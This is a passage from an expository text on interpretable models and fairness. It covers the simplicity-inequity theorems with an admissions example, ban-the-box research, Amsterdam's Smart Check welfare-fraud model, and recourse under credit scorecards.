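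Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models that spread credit across many inputs, as the EBM does, because these are more likely to show readers a possible bias. Caruana, a co-author, helped create the EBM, but the experiments support the advice on this point. The advice conflicts with the usual preference for short models, and it does not establish which account of race is true. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran and Das Mahapatra, 2023) proposes the opposite remedy of removing redundant inputs so that the EBM does not build meaningless pairs from them. This makes the surfaces easier to read, but if one of the discarded inputs is race or sex, it also removes the curve that might have prompted questions.

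Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tuned an EBM on census incomes to predict high incomes at more similar rates for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, and the AUC stayed at about 0.93. They take the lower ranking as evidence that the model relies less on sex. Chang's results suggest that correlated inputs may instead have taken over some of its influence. An auditor cannot tell which happened from the curve for sex, and has to compare the predictions for men and women directly, as with a black box.

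## College admissions: a proof that simple rules can cost equity

A readable model can lose accuracy because it leaves out information, as the additive models did on some datasets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) that leaving out information can also make a model less fair. Their argument applies to any process that ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them, such as college admissions, hiring or lending.

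### True values, cells and disadvantage

In the model, each applicant has a profile, a list of facts such as grades and essay quality, and belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function *f* maps each profile to the applicant's true value to the college. Two applicants with the same profile have the same true value whatever their group, so a college that knows the whole profile learns nothing more about an applicant's value from their group.

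Members of D are at a disadvantage because fewer of them have the valuable profiles. Write *μ*(*x*, A) for the share of all applicants who have profile *x* and belong to A, and *μ*(*x*, D) for the matching share in D. The disadvantage condition is that

if *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′), then *μ*(*x*, A) / *μ*(*x*, D) > *μ*(*x*′, A) / *μ*(*x*′, D)

In words, the ratio of A to D rises with every step up in value.

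A simple rule sorts profiles into cells. Each cell fixes some facts and leaves the rest open, as in "high grades, any essay". Everyone in a cell gets the same score, which is the average true value of its members. Short decision trees work this way, and so does any rule that drops some of the inputs. The college admits people from the highest-scoring cell down, and draws lots in the last cell if there isn't room for everyone in it.

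Efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every possible number of places, and better on both for at least one number.

### Ninety applicants with high grades

The paper's example of this problem is a college that stops reading essays. The invented numbers below show how the problem arises among 90 applicants who all have high grades.

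| | Strong essay (value 1.0) | Weak essay (value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 20 |
| Group D | 10 | 20 |

The disadvantage condition holds because group A outnumbers group D four to one among applicants with strong essays, and the two groups are the same size among those with weak essays.

The college has 50 places. If it ignores essays, all 90 applicants fall into one cell with a score of (50 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.6) / 90 = 0.822. It then fills the places by lottery, and on average a third of them go to D.

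Suppose the college instead admits D's ten strong essay writers first, leaves the other 80 applicants in one cell with an average value of 0.8, and draws 40 of them by lot. This raises both measures. The average value of those admitted becomes (10 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.8) / 50 = 0.84. A quarter of the 80 belong to D, so D can expect 10 + 10 = 20 places, or 40%.

Now suppose the college still ignores essays but looks at each applicant's group. The average is 0.867 in A and 0.733 in D, so a college that cares only about efficiency will rank all of A above all of D. A's 60 applicants are enough to fill every place, so D gets none. The table compares these rules with two others.

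| Rule for filling 50 places | Average value | D's share |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 0.822 | 33% |
| Grades, but D's strong essays first | 0.840 | 40% |
| Grades, but A's weak essays last | 0.886 | 43% |
| Grades and group | 0.867 | 0% |
| True value | 1.000 | 20% |

The last row shows the limit of the argument, because the most accurate rule is worse for D than ignoring essays. Ranking by true value fills every place with a strong essay writer, and only ten of those belong to D. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own worked example, for some numbers of places, ranking by true value also gives D a smaller share than a one-input rule does. They prove that some more complex rule is both more accurate and more equitable, but that rule need not be the most accurate one.

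### The two theorems

Both theorems concern rules with at least one cell that mixes people of different true values:

1. **Improvement.** Every simple rule of this kind can be strictly improved in efficiency and equity together.
2. **Incentive.** If such a rule ignores group membership, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity.

The proof of the improvement theorem works by re-ranking applicants whom the rule has misplaced. If a cell ignores group, some of the applicants with its most valuable profile belong to D, and they are more valuable than the cell's average. The proof moves a few of them into their own cell, higher in the ranking. Neither measure then falls, whatever the number of places, and both rise for some numbers of places. In other cells, the proof moves A's least valuable applicants down.

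The proof is harder when a rule's mixed cells already separate the groups. In that case, the disadvantage condition implies that the rule must score people from A above people from D for at least one profile. The proof then moves some of those people from A down, some of those from D up, or both. In the essay example, splitting by group gives strong essay writers a score of 0.867 in A and 0.733 in D. Moving D's ten strong writers to the top raises D's share from 0% to 20% and the average value from 0.867 to 0.893.

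The proof sometimes involves moving only some of the applicants who share a profile and a group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this can be unavoidable, so the better rule may have to choose at random between identical applicants, which a college would find hard to explain to those it rejects.

The disadvantage condition implies that in any mixture of profiles, A's members have a higher average value than D's. The incentive theorem follows because splitting a cell by group moves A up and D down. A college that reads the essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, but once it stops reading them, membership of D becomes a sign of a weaker essay, and D's best writers cannot show that theirs are strong.

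Group membership can even be a better predictor than a real qualification. Suppose a job requires any two of three skills, and each person in A has a 90% chance of having each skill, compared with 10% in D. The groups are the same size, and an employer will hire half of all applicants after asking each of them one question. If the employer asks about one of the skills and hires everyone who has it, 91% of the hires will be suitable, compared with 97% if it asks about group membership and hires everyone in A. An algorithm that builds a very short model could favor group membership for the same reason. On the Broward County records, however, CORELS never selected race even though it was available, so the incentive is not always strong enough to affect a real model.

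### Does the better rule have to use group membership?

In the essay example, D's members wrote a fifth of the strong essays and half of the weak ones. Each time a college that ignores group replaces an applicant who wrote a weak essay with one who wrote a strong essay, D loses 0.3 of a place on average. Such a college therefore cannot raise the average value without lowering D's share. The rules that improve both measures treat two people with the same grades and the same essay differently because of their group.

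Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this, and explain that their improved rules use group membership mainly to undo the harm that simplification causes. They add that the groups need not be racial, since a college could define disadvantage by region or schooling, which selection processes often take into account.

If the groups are racial, the better rule is what American lawyers call disparate treatment. The Supreme Court ended race-based affirmative action in 2023, and California and Michigan had already barred colleges from considering race, so an American college could not lawfully give D's strong writers priority because of their race. Yet a model that ignores race can still have unequal effects, as the Broward County rule list did. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, adds that discarding data on race makes bias harder to detect. In an example using college admissions data,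 *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) found that including race could increase both equity and efficiency.

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) shows that the case for banning an input can depend on whether group membership is available. In its model, a regulator controls the inputs, a college then chooses the most accurate rule, and unfairness is the difference between the groups' error rates. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, and that a test identifies the qualified people perfectly in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other. Without the test, the college is wrong about half of each group. With it, the error rates are 0% and 40%. A regulator who cares only about equal error rates would ban the test. If the regulator can treat the groups differently, it can instead blur the first group's scores until both error rates are 40%,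 which is better for both groups than a ban.

The general result has the same form. If a regulator may use group membership, banning a test that would change decisions for the worse-off group is a mistake, no matter how the regulator weighs fairness against accuracy. If the regulator may not use group membership, simplifying the rule by dropping the test can be a reasonable way to protect a disadvantaged group, and can be the best choice for a regulator who cares enough about fairness.

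*Efficacy vs Equity* uses data from Texas to simulate adding scores from the SAT or ACT, the standard American admissions tests, to a race-blind policy based on students' rank. In the simulation, minority enrolment fell significantly, while college grades and four-year graduation rates barely improved. As in the last row of the essay table, more information made the outcome less equal.

*Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2021) proves the improvement theorem without assuming that D is disadvantaged, for rules that ignore group membership. The proof again works by promoting high-scoring members of D. It also holds for a different measure of fairness, which gives extra weight to mistakes that hurt D and counts a perfectly accurate rule as perfectly fair.

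The theorem holds even without the disadvantage condition, which weakens its link to inequality. If the college admitted A's 40 strong writers first instead, the average value would still rise, to 0.936, and A's share would rise from 67% to 88%. The college can improve on a coarse cell in a way that favours either group, so the gain in equity comes from deciding to favour D as well as from the extra information. The incentive theorem is more closely connected to disadvantage, because it explains why a college with no interest in discriminating might start to discriminate.

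### Ban the box

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the incentive theorem to "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. These policies are meant to help people with records, particularly black men, who are more likely to have one. But hiding records also removes a fact that black applicants without one could have used in their favor.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent employers about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men. According to EconoFact's *The Effects of 'Ban the Box' on the Employment of Black Men*, white applicants had only a slight advantage over similar black applicants when employers could ask about criminal records. After ban-the-box policies stopped employers from asking, white applicants were 43% more likely to get a callback. Black men with records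 gained a little, but those without records lost more.

The pattern fits the theorem, but the employers did not behave like the theorem's decision-maker, who uses whatever information predicts best. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* notes that a GED, a certificate for people who did not finish high school, predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Yet employers called back applicants with a GED as often as those with a high school diploma. This suggests that they relied on a stereotype rather than an accurate estimate, and that the missing information does not fully explain the pattern.

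The effect on employment is also less certain than the effect on callbacks. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, concluded that the policies led employers to discriminate against minority men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in how that study recorded the laws. The estimates from one national survey changed little, but those from a larger survey no longer showed a significant effect.

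### Which models the theorems cover

The definition of a simple rule covers short decision trees and models that drop inputs. A more general version covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives each cell its average true value. Rule lists can qualify, and so can a scorecard if the college assigns each points total the average value of the applicants who have it.

The theorems do not cover linear models, because a weighted sum can give every profile its own score and so need not have any cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave this case open, and Agarwal also excludes it. The theorems do not cover additive models either.

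A black box can have the same problem as a simple rule. A neural network that never receives the essays also has to treat strong and weak writers alike. The harm comes from discarding information, so replacing a black box with a readable model adds to the harm only if the readable model discards more. Small models often match large ones in accuracy, which suggests that they sometimes discard little useful information. The theorems do not establish how large the loss is, and it may change the outcome for only a tiny fraction of the applicants.

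If a complex rule is fairer, a regulator could still inspect it. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that the best regulation of private algorithms requires disclosure but places no other restriction on how companies train them. Such disclosure would help an expert auditor more than it would help a rejected applicant.

### Assumptions that may fail in practice

In the model, the college knows the true value of every profile. A real college has to estimate these values from past students, and finer cells contain fewer students. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that a complex rule may therefore do worse on new applicants, as a complex credit model can.

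The disadvantage condition is also strict, since a lower average for D is not enough to meet it. In one of the paper's examples, the average value is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D. But D has the higher average both among people with a certain attribute (0.825 versus 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 versus 0.047). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once each is divided into the same subgroups. A college that knew only about this attribute would help D by taking group membership into account.

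Another assumption is that the same profile indicates the same ability in both groups. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites research in which application essays correlated more strongly with household income than SAT scores did. If paid coaching improves essays, a strong essay from a poorer student may indicate more ability than an equally strong one from a richer student. The college would then need to know an applicant's background even if it read every essay.

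The theorems also assume a fixed pool of applicants. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither test. Those five can't apply to a college that requires a test. Dropping the requirement lets them apply, but the college loses information about everyone else. In simulations based on records from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved academic merit, diversity and fairness between individuals in some settings and worsened all three in others.

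Experiments on trained models have similarly mixed results. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the trade-off between fairness and simplicity as complex and data-dependent. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examines models that must be sparse, meaning small, while staying close to the best accuracy. Tighter size limits narrowed the range of fairness the models could achieve at both ends, so a developer who insists on a very small model may rule out the fairest models as well as some of the most discriminatory. The sparser models consistently disadvantaged women on statistical parity, but the pattern was different on another measure.

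## Amsterdam's welfare check: an interpretable model that was still biased

Unlike the college in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof, which knows every applicant's true value, a welfare office has only its staff's past judgments. Amsterdam trained an interpretable model on such judgments to select welfare applications for investigation. The model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), was an explainable boosting machine. The city gave it no protected attributes, tested it for bias, corrected some of the bias it found and let outsiders inspect the result. The model was still biased when the city tried it on live applications in 2023.

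### A city with reasons to be careful

Dutch welfare algorithms had a bad record. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*, describes the worst case, a national algorithm meant to detect child care benefit fraud. The resulting scandal involved false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021.

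Amsterdam had used an older tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. According to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, more than a hundred municipalities used the scorecard over two decades. It consisted of a spreadsheet and a script, and its risk indicators included working as a taxi driver. The calculation was simple, but readers couldn't see how it worked until Lighthouse obtained the software and reconstructed it.

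The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the first step in its checks, in which a caseworker reads every application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. Payments may stop during an investigation, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), errors can lead to debt because people who receive too much have to pay it back.

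### Fifteen inputs and a cut-off

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Like the pneumonia model, it began with a starting value and added an amount for each input, taken from a readable curve. It then converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

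According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. On the model's log-odds scale, that means any total above 0.24.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision, so a flag did not lead directly to a refusal. Staff could also send on applications that the model had not flagged.

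### The welfare recipients' council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members remained unpersuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

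openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists the objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and the model then still used year of birth. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and doing so without democratic control. Its letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. The city's own figures are consistent with this. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and if more than half of the investigations found nothing, fewer than 3.5% had a problem that the city could detect.

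On the council's advice, the city removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but it continued with the project. The council needed only the list of inputs to object to age, and a developer can publish such a list as easily for a neural network as for an additive model.

### Four measures of the first model

The city then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again to see which flags were justified, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's percentages for the first model imply the following counts for every 1,000 people in each group.

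| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed investigation | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, did not need it | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, needed investigation | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, did not need it | 393 | 226 |

From these counts, one can calculate the three measures used earlier for the bank and COMPAS, along with the one Amsterdam chose.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
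|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags among all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags among people who did not need investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share (wrong flags among the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, which was worse for Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the two groups' underlying rates differ. In these data, 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants counted as needing investigation.

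The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that rate more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate because it requires checking only the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people did not warrant investigation, and the city had to rely on its caseworkers' opinion for that.

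But the city's measure, the false positive share, makes the gap look smaller. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not need investigation. Fewer non-Dutch applicants, as a proportion of their group, did not need investigation, so their false positive share was only 1.3 times that of Dutch applicants, although their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The 1.7 ratio is the one that matters to a non-Dutch applicant who had made no mistake.

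Even by the city's own measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team had also measured the errors of the city's caseworkers, which few developers do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

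### Reweighting the past investigations

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it reweighted the training data, much as in the experiment on the digital lender's applications. Lighthouse gives the direction of the changes but not the weights. Under the usual formula, the method works like this, with invented numbers:

1. Divide the past cases into four piles by nationality (Western or non-Western) and by label (worth investigating or not). Suppose there are 100 cases from each group, and that investigators judged 50 of the Western and 70 of the non-Western cases worth investigating.
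2. Work out how large each pile would be if both groups had the overall rate, which is 60%. Each group would then have 60 cases worth investigating and 40 that were not.
3. Divide the expected number by the actual one to get the weight. A Western case worth investigating counts as 60/50 = 1.2 cases, and a non-Western one as 60/70 = 0.86. Among the cases not worth investigating, a Western one counts as 40/50 = 0.8 and a non-Western one as 40/30 = 1.33.
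4. Train the model again, counting each error according to its weight.

Nationality is never an input, but the curves change because some inputs are correlated with it. If non-Western applicants had more addresses on file, for example, the first model's curve for addresses would partly reflect their higher rate of positive labels, and the new weights would flatten it.

The correction worked on the city's measure, and the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. But the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The city had also corrected only for nationality. The first model had already given full-time parents a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap was wider after the reweighting.

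Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole do not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that such gaps are hard to detect.

### The pilot

The city next ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse says this pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's research website gives April to August.

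The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed it.

The 22% figure is less certain than it looks, and Lighthouse gives no margin of error for it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. If both rates were twice as high, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would be a poor explanation for it.

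The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive, which is a reasonable description given the small numbers. On performance, Lighthouse's account is better supported because it published the underlying counts, and the city's summary gives none. Even so, the comparison with caseworkers is weak. In the Pulitzer Center's article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the old process, which left no direct comparison.

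### Which faults a reader of the model could have seen

One weakness of Smart Check was its training labels, which recorded whether earlier investigators had judged a case worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgment was subjective. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whom the city consulted, points out that if staff had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

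The curves could not have exposed this. A rising curve for earlier benefit claims shows that past claims add to the score, but not whether people with past claims make more errors or whether investigators searched their files harder. Doctors recognised the asthma mistake because they knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how many addresses an honest welfare applicant should have.

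The mix of training cases was a separate problem, which the model's structure could help reveal. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged 7% of people in practice. In this kind of additive model, the starting value roughly reflects the average rate in the training data. A rate of one half gives a starting value of about 0, while a rate of 7% gives −2.59. Anyone who compared the starting value with the city's statistics could have seen that it implied far too many problem cases.

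The cut-off of 0.56 made little sense without a correction for this. An average training case needed only another 0.24 to be flagged. Subtracting 2.59 to allow for the lower rate gives an applicant exactly at the cut-off about a 9% chance of needing investigation. For that chance to be 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. This calculation takes the caseworkers' 7% as the true rate and assumes the inputs mean the same for past cases and new applicants, so it shows only the scale of the error. Lighthouse also concludes from the pilot results that the cut-off was too low, and considers this part of the failure easy to fix.

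The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had tuned its correction to people it had previously investigated, then used the model on all applicants. If the difference between nationalities was smaller among new applicants, the correction would have been too large, and the model would have flagged too many Dutch people. This explanation is plausible, but Lighthouse's data do not confirm it. It also does not explain the change between men and women, because the city made no correction for sex.

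Whatever caused the reversal, the model's curves could not have shown it. Smart Check had no curve for nationality or sex, and its other curves were the same after the pilot as before. The team could detect the reversal only by counting wrong flags in each group, as one would for a black box. A flagged applicant given a perfect explanation of their score would still not have known that people in their group were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

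### What outsiders could check

Amsterdam deserves credit for its openness. When Lighthouse requested the code and documents in early 2023, the city supplied them immediately, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. It also shared several versions of the model, which let the reporters see how Smart Check would score an invented applicant. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code designed to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

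European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing real applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters, who worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data. The officials returned only totals, which covered eight ways of dividing applicants by sex, age, nationality or parenthood, across the training, test and pilot stages, before and after reweighting. The audit found the bias against parents, which the city had missed because it had never checked for it.

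The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall pattern was the same. Because the totals divided people by only one trait at a time, the reporters could not test de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

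Most of this audit would have worked as well on a black box, because it needed only the model's predictions and the outcomes for each group. Lighthouse had already found bias in Rotterdam's model, which used boosted trees. Amsterdam's willingness to disclose its work mattered more for the audit than its choice of an explainable boosting machine.

Disclosure can also mislead if nobody updates it. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as "Out of use", but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the city's claims from before the pilot. One is that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry omits the pilot's results.

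### After the cancellation

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, cancelled Smart Check. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to refine the model, but acknowledged that the city could not be certain the model was not discriminating. The city council accepted the decision in April 2024. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

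Applications are now screened by caseworkers again, although the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that many of the criticisms of the model also apply to them. In a letter to the city council, the city was already responding to a request to explain how it prevented bias in handling applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). It later promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

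The welfare department has ruled out using AI to assess applicants again, according to its policy adviser Harry Bodaar. The city has not given up algorithms elsewhere. In October 2023, a month before the cancellation, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) told its audit office that doing without them entirely was neither possible nor desirable. NL Digital Government reports that departments now work through a set of quality criteria for new systems, starting with whether the city should want the system at all. The Participation Council had raised that question about Smart Check. The city discontinued the council in 2024, but openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* describes a new citizen panel that takes part throughout the development of an image-recognition project.

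In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government algorithms that profile people by risk, and for public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that a widespread lack of transparency makes the harm worse because people cannot challenge the systems. Amsterdam's experience supports the concern that such algorithms discriminate, but secrecy was not the cause there. De Zwart suggests using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied.

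## Refused loans: transparent models that leave the applicant nothing to change

Publishing a model helps a refused applicant whose file contains a mistake. If the file is correct, the applicant needs to be able to change something that would reverse the decision. Researchers call this ability recourse, and a completely transparent model may not provide it.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores at least 4 points on this invented card.

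| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past two years | 3 |
| An account more than five years old | 2 |
| Fewer than three recent credit applications | 1 |

A newcomer who opened a first account last year, missed a payment in the spring and recently made three applications has a total score of 0. The score will rise to 1 if they stop applying, but nothing else they do this year can raise it further, even if the bank shows them a clear scorecard.

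The newcomer could eventually qualify by waiting, because two years after the missed payment they could have 3 + 1 = 4 points. But if the first line read "has never missed a payment", the newcomer could never score more than 3 and would always be refused.

### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as the solution to an optimisation problem. For a person with inputs *x* whom the model *f* refuses, find the change *a* that

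minimises cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* in *A*(*x*)

Here +1 means approval, and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes available to this person. It excludes becoming younger, giving back a doctorate or having half a credit card. If no change in the set leads to approval, the person has no recourse.

The method covers linear models, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, as scorecards and logistic regressions do. For these, the approval condition becomes

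Σ *wⱼaⱼ* ≥ −Σ *wⱼxⱼ*

The left side is the number of points the person would gain by changing the inputs they can change. The right side is their current shortfall, with the threshold included as a constant. The newcomer's shortfall is 4 and the largest possible gain is 1, so simple arithmetic is enough to prove that the newcomer has no recourse.

Longer models need integer programming, which is optimisation over whole-number choices. The software lists the allowed new values for each changeable input, assigns each value a penalty and a yes-or-no variable, and allows at most one "yes" per input. It then uses branch and bound, as CORELS does, to search for the combination that covers the shortfall with the lowest total penalty. The search either finds a change and proves that none with a lower penalty works, or proves that no allowed change works. In the experiments, this took less than a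 tenth of a second per person.

Ustun and colleagues use percentiles to measure the cost of a change, meaning how hard it is to make. If a change would move an applicant's income from the 40th to the 55th percentile and their debt from the 70th to the 50th, its cost is the larger of the two shifts, 0.20. This treats a 20-percentile shift in income as just as hard as one in debt, which is convenient but may be wrong for any particular person.

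### Recourse in three credit datasets

Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regressions on records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a penalty that pushes the model to drop inputs. The penalty barely affected the error rate, but while every refused customer had some way to win approval when it was small, larger penalties left some with none. For the rest, the median difficulty of the changes needed rose from 0.20 to 0.39 on the study's scale.

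Larger penalties produced shorter models, which are easier to read. The researchers warn against inferring a general link between penalties and recourse, and they trace the problem to one input, whether the customer had ever defaulted. They suggest asking about recent defaults instead, which is also how the two versions of the newcomer's card differ.

On a second dataset, Give Me Some Credit, they trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same records without the 14,380 people under 35. This exclusion reproduces a common gap in the data, since lenders have few records of young adults. With both models set to approve 10% of people, the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second.

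The third experiment used the German Credit data and left out gender. The cost of recourse still differed between men and women with the same outcome and similar predicted risk. The paper lists the options for one matched pair, a woman who had asked for a loan of $7,432 and a man who had asked for $15,857. Every option for either of them involved borrowing about half as much or less. An applicant who needs the full amount may not regard that as recourse.

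### Refusals that no action can reverse

A proof that someone has no recourse is only as reliable as the list of allowed changes. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) adds links between inputs. For example, an applicant who gains two years of account history must also become two years older. The method lists every profile a person could reach, called the reachable set, and runs the model on each one. If every profile leads to a refusal, the person's prediction is fixed. The method works for any type of model, but it can prove that a prediction is fixed only when the inputs take a limited number of values.

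In one invented example, a lender knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are at least 60. The most accurate rule refuses people who meet both conditions, because 27 of those 42 would default. The other 15 are refused even though they would repay. Nobody can undo an earlier application or become younger, so the prediction is fixed for all 42.

Sometimes accuracy alone guarantees recourse. Suppose 10% of the good borrowers in a dataset have profiles in an applicant's reachable set. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 10% of the good borrowers must approve at least one of those profiles, so the applicant has recourse whatever the model's form.

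Kothari and colleagues tested three types of model on three lending datasets. The table gives the share of refused applicants with no recourse.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The readable model has no consistent advantage. A lender that compared only accuracy would not notice when one model left more refused applicants with no way to get approved. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest both had an AUC of about 0.78, but the random forest left an extra 9% of refused applicants in that position.

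Software that recommends changes can also give impossible advice. For the logistic regression on the FICO data, the earlier tool from Ustun and colleagues recommended a change for 85.9% of refused applicants, although only 77.8% had recourse. For 41.1%, the recommended change broke one of the links between inputs. DiCE, a popular tool, made the same kind of mistake for 42.1% of the applicants whom XGBoost refused.

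### What an American refusal notice must contain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that these reasons must be specific and genuine, that the lender may not omit a principal one, and that lenders usually give no more than four.

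The official commentary suggests two ways to find the reasons for a refusal from a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each line with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the lines where the applicant falls furthest below the average.

On the invented card, the only way to total 4 is 3 points for payments plus 1 for applications, and the only way to total 5 is 3 for payments plus 2 for the age of accounts. If half of the people just above the pass mark have each total, they average 3 points for payments, 1 for the age of accounts and 0.5 for applications. The newcomer has 0 on every line, so the notice would list the missed payment, the short credit history and the recent applications, in that order.

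A scorecard makes this duty easy to meet, because the reasons come straight from the decision rule. A lender with a neural network has to rely on something like SHAP, which may give different reasons on different runs. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The newcomer's notice is accurate and complete, but it lists nothing they could change to get a loan this year.

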